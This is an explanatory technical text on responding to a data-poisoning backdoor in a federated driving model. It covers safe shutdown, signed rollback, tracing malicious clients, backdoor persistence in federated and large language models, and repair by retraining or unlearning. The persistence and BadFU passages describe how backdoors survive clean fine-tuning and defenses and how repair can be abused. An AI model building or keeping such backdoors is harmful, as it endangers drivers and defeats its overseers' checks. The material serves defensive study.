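Suppose a fleet is already driving with the yellow-sticker backdoor, and the maker discovers it after several cars miss stop signs. The maker has to make the cars safe first, because tracing the poison and building a clean model can take weeks. Most of the evidence on tracing and repair comes from image classifiers and language models that aren't used in vehicles.

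### Making the cars safe

The quickest measure is to switch off the function that uses the model. If the model only explains dashboard lights, drivers lose little, but if it plans the car's path, a person has to drive or the car has to stay parked. The car should switch the function off only while parked or after handing over to the driver, since losing it in traffic is dangerous. It should also check that the shutdown command is signed by the manufacturer, because otherwise an attacker could use the command to stop the fleet.

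If the maker knows the trigger, it can restrict where the cars use the model. If the trigger involves stop signs, for example, the cars could keep using the model on motorways, which have none, perhaps with a fallback controller limiting what the planner may do. If the maker doesn't know the trigger, such a restriction gives little protection because the trigger could be on any road.

Returning to an older release keeps the function running, but a well-protected car will not install one. Old releases still have valid signatures, so an attacker could send a car last year's release and exploit a flaw the maker has since fixed. To prevent this, cars that follow Uptane reject signed files with a lower version number than those they already have.

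The maker can restore the old weights without weakening the rule by signing them again under a new number. If release 8 is poisoned and release 7 is clean, the maker publishes the weights of release 7 as release 9. The cars accept it because 9 is higher than 8, and an attacker can't do the same without the maker's keys. If the number is in the signed description and not in the weights file, the file's hash stays the same and the earlier test results still apply. A car that has kept the old adapter needs to download only the new description.

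Release 9 should bring back only the old weights. If release 8 also fixed a security flaw in the driving software, the maker should keep that fix and test the old weights with the newer software. The maker might also let cars return to release 7 automatically when the runtime comparison raises an alarm. But an attacker could then provoke alarms to force a downgrade, so cars should return only to a release the maker has approved in advance for this purpose.

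Cars without a connection keep the poisoned model until they reconnect. If 70% of the remaining cars connected each day, a fleet of a million would still have 27,000 cars on release 8 after three days. The maker could have each release stop working if the car hasn't reached the server for, say, two weeks. This would also disable the function for owners in remote areas, and an attacker could disable it by jamming a car's connection for long enough.

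The server should also stop training, and reject any late update whose version tag shows that the car started from a poisoned model.

### Tracing the poison to rounds and cars

If engineers know the trigger, they can look for the round in which the poison entered by testing stored versions of the model. The backdoor's success rate should start to rise at about that round, though a slow attack may raise it too gradually to show a clear start. Running 100 versions on 1,000 clips of stickered stop signs would take no more computation than testing one round's updates on recorded scenes, as in the earlier example.

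To find the clients responsible, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, start from one input that the finished model got wrong. They give each client an influence score:

s_i = −Σ η_t ∇L(x, y; w(t)) · Δ_i(t), over the stored rounds t in which client i took part

Here x is the input and y is the model's wrong answer. L is the model's error if y is treated as correct, ∇L is its gradient, and η_t is the learning rate. A positive score means the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely. With a single weight, a gradient of −2 and a learning rate of 1, an update of +0.03 scores +0.06 and an update of −0.01 scores −0.02.

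An honest client can also score highly. A car that drives mostly on motorways teaches the model to keep going almost everywhere, so the car looks responsible for a missed stop sign. The method therefore computes a second score from an unrelated input paired with the same answer. The motorway car should score highly on both inputs, while a malicious client should score highly only on the one with the trigger. The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores and picks out the groups that fit the malicious pattern.

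Jia and colleagues tested this on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, usually with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and updates stored every tenth round. The method classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly, compared with 0% to 96% for a detector that ran during training. With a small change, the tracing method also distinguished backdoor errors from ordinary mistakes, correctly identifying 96% of the backdoor errors and 98% of the ordinary ones. This would help a maker that has only a few unexplained incidents.

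Attackers who act rarely are harder to trace. When each malicious client had a 20% chance of attacking in each round, the method missed 35% of them. Jia and colleagues point out that the attack's success rate also fell, from 68% to 20%. But a 20% chance of driving past a stop sign is still unacceptable for a car.

A fleet would also need a fuller archive, because if the server stores only every tenth round, a car that took part once has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the archive.

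Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, trace the answers of a language model. Because the shared model is an average of the clients' models, ProToken can swap one client's version of a layer into it, keep the layer's input the same, and measure how strongly the output supports the token that the model chose:

P_i = Σ h_i · g, over the answer's tokens and the selected layers

Here h_i is the layer's output with client i's weights, and g is the gradient of the chosen token's score with respect to this output. The method examines only layers near the end of the model, which kept the calculation under two seconds in the tests.

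The tests used models with 270 million to 1 billion parameters. With six clients, two of them malicious, ProToken identified a malicious client 98.62% of the time on average. With 55 clients, 25 of them malicious, it did so 92% of the time on one model and 95% on another. These tests are easier than they sound, because a random guess would be right 33% of the time with six clients and 45% with 55.

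ProToken also compares clients within a single round. If an attacker left after round 40, every honest car in round 100 would start from a model that already had the backdoor, and all their models might support the bad answer about equally. The maker would have to run ProToken on stored data from around round 40.

Both methods need each client's own update or model. With secure aggregation, the server has only the sum for each round, so it may identify a suspicious round but not the car responsible. If cars rotate their pseudonyms, the server can't add up one car's influence over several rounds, or exclude that car afterwards, unless an authority links the names. Cars could keep their updates and hand them over after an incident, and a hash filed in advance would reveal any changes. But a malicious car could refuse, and some honest ones would be offline.

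### Will honest training remove the backdoor?

A backdoor may fade on its own as training continues, but not reliably enough for a maker to wait. *Neurotoxin* (2022) explains that a backdoor fades when honest clients change the weights that hold it, so it should last longer in weights they rarely change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that even a weak word-prediction backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds after a single attack. They suspect that backdoors triggered by common phrases fade sooner because honest clients' data also contain those phrases.

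Researchers measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its success rate stays above a threshold after the attack ends. *Chameleon* (2023) defines this formally. With a threshold of 3%, *SDBA* (2024) reports lifespans of 36, 118 and 166 rounds for three attacks on an LSTM, an older type of language network. Backdoors lasted much longer in GPT-2.

More recent federated tests found little or no fading. In *BackFed* (2025), attackers controlled 10% of the clients and attacked two small language models for 200 rounds. The backdoor still worked more than 95% of the time throughout the next 200 rounds, which would be over six months at one round a night. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), an image classifier kept its backdoor after the malicious clients left at round 400, although the server used the FLAME defense. Two older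 attacks faded gradually in the same test.

Tests on larger language models have mostly used centralized training, and their results vary widely. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary backdoors in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models lost 50% to 70% of their effect after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. The paper's own attack used trigger words chosen so that poisoned examples changed the model in much the same direction as clean ones. Clean fine-tuning therefore reinforced the backdoor, which kept over 99% of its effect.

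The effect of retraining on clean data also depends on the learning rate. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested models that reason in internal numbers instead of written words. After 25 passes through clean data at low learning rates, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time. At a higher learning rate, its success fell to between 0% and 69%, depending on the regularisation, while normal accuracy stayed at 99% or above. Stronger retraining may be worth trying, but the maker can't tell whether it has worked without testing the trigger.

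In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, and the model's normal accuracy was almost the same as a clean model's. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model still worked 17% of the time near the end of an extended run of clean training. Further training reduced this rate, but more training on the original data alone did not eliminate the backdoor.

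Poison in the base model can be even more persistent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the data used to train a 4-billion-parameter model. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the backdoor succeeded in at least one of 32 attempts 92.0% of the time, and after two more stages the rate was 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate was only 13.1% after the first stage and 10.5% at the end. Returning to an earlier federated round won't remove poison that came from the base model.

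### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is to restart from a checkpoint (a stored copy of the model) that predates the attack. This gives the best evidence that the backdoor is gone, because that copy never contained the poisoned update. Cao, Jia and colleagues object in *FedRecover* (2022) that the server may not know which copy is clean, because it may not know when the attack began. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes SIFU, a method that uses the clients' past contributions to estimate how far back the server has to go.

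A server that has stored the clients' updates can try to repeat the training without the malicious clients. Adding up the honest updates again doesn't work, because the clients computed them for a different model. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the result was little better than random guessing. Their method, FedRecover, corrects each stored update for the change in the model:

g_new ≈ g_old + H (w_new − w_old)

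Here g_old is the gradient that the client originally sent, w_old is the model it started from, and w_new is the model now under repair. H estimates how the gradient changes when the weights change. Estimation errors build up, so honest clients do real training in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. They also train whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

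In a test on handwritten digits with 40 malicious clients out of 100, FedRecover cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%. Full retraining achieved the same result, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work on average. It also worked when the detector had missed some malicious clients or wrongly flagged some honest ones.

FedRecover works better when the clients are a few manufacturers than when they are the individual cars of a large fleet. It estimates a Hessian matrix, H, from each client's own recent training, and every client in the tests took part in every round. A car that the server selects only once or twice in 100 rounds provides too little information for this estimate. The tests also used small networks, not language models.

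FedEraser, an earlier method from *Federated Unlearning* (2020), stores updates only every few rounds and has honest clients correct them with a little new training. If the server stores updates every second round and the clients do half their usual training, the repair is 2 / 0.5 = 4 times as fast as retraining. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) divides training into time windows and rebuilds the model for an affected window, using new client updates only at certain stages.

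The server could also subtract the malicious updates from the current model, as *FedTrident* does in its road-condition tests. This takes almost no computation, but it doesn't undo the changes that later training made in response to the poison. If a malicious car raised a weight by 0.03 in round 40 and honest cars have since lowered it by 0.02 to compensate, subtracting 0.03 leaves the weight 0.02 too low. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) warns that such subtraction often leaves some malicious influence behind. Its method optimises new updates to remove the poison, combines them into one direction and subtracts that from the model.

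Unlearning methods for language models change the model's behaviour directly. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to minimise

L_unlearn + λ L_retain

The first term penalises the model for retaining what it should forget, the second penalises errors on what it should keep, and λ sets the balance. According to the paper, LoRA suits this task because the unwanted knowledge is usually a small part of the model's knowledge. *Oblivionis* (2025) combines federated training and unlearning for language models, but its main benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, measure whether a model forgets chosen text, so they don't show that the method can remove a backdoor.

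Unlearning also needs examples of the poison. *MUBox* (2025) found that unlearning's success against poison in image models varied greatly with the attack, even when the owner had identified the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) considers an owner who has found only some of the poisoned data. Even retraining from scratch without that data then fails, because the remaining poison reintroduces the backdoor. A carmaker that excludes only some of the malicious cars could have the same problem.

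Attackers can exploit the repair process too. In *BadFU* (2025), a malicious client behaves normally during training and then activates a backdoor by asking the server to remove some of its data. A client could do this by contributing poisoned data along with data that cancels its effect, then withdrawing the cancelling data. A maker that lets owners delete their contributions should test the model again after each batch of deletions.

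The last option is to train the model further on correct examples, as Ye and colleagues did in their repair. Once the maker knows about the yellow sticker, it can include stickered signs in those examples, but a second backdoor with a different trigger might survive.

### Poison at round 40, discovery at round 100

Suppose poison enters in round 40, the maker discovers it after round 100, and the server has saved the model after every 20th round. The copy from round 40 already contains the poison, so the last clean one is from round 20. For checkpoints every c rounds, entry in round e and discovery after round f, the number of rounds to repeat is

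f − c ⌊(e − 1) / c⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In this case it is 100 − 20 = 80 rounds. If the poison had entered one round later, the copy from round 40 would be clean and the cars would repeat only 60.

The table compares the methods for rounds of 100 cars with 34-megabyte adapters.

| Repair | Rounds of training for the cars | What the server must have stored | Evidence that the backdoor is gone |
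|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the base model | 100 | The base model | Strong, if the base model and remaining cars are clean |
| Restart from round 20 | 80 | Five adapters, 170 MB | Strong, if the entry round is also right |
| FedRecover | At least 32 | All models and updates, 343 GB | 1% attack success on handwritten digits |
| FedEraser | Equivalent to 25 | Updates from every second round, 170 GB | Method designed for deleting data |
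| Subtract malicious updates | 0 | All updates, 340 GB | Weak, because some influence may remain |
| Unlearning or safe training on the server | 0 | Clips that show the trigger | Covers only the known trigger |

FedRecover saves at most 68% here, not 88%, because 25 of its training rounds are fixed and the original run was shorter than the 1,000 to 2,000 rounds Cao and colleagues used.

Adapters are so small that the maker has little reason to save only every 20th one. Saving all 100 would take 3.4 gigabytes and let training restart from round 39, so the cars would repeat 61 rounds instead of 80. At one round a night, that saves nearly three weeks.

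If the maker knows the trigger but not the round in which the poisoned update entered, it can test the trigger on the saved copies of the model. Suppose the backdoor works 0% of the time after round 20, 2% after round 40 and 30% after round 60. If the model normally misses 2% of stop signs, the copy from round 40 looks clean even though it is already poisoned. Going back to the copy from round 20 discards another 20 rounds of training but is probably worth it.

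If the trigger is unknown too, no test can show that any of the copies is clean. The safest choice is then to retrain from the base model for all 100 rounds, or from a different base model if the maker suspects its supplier. The maker must also exclude the malicious cars from the new training, or they can plant the backdoor again.
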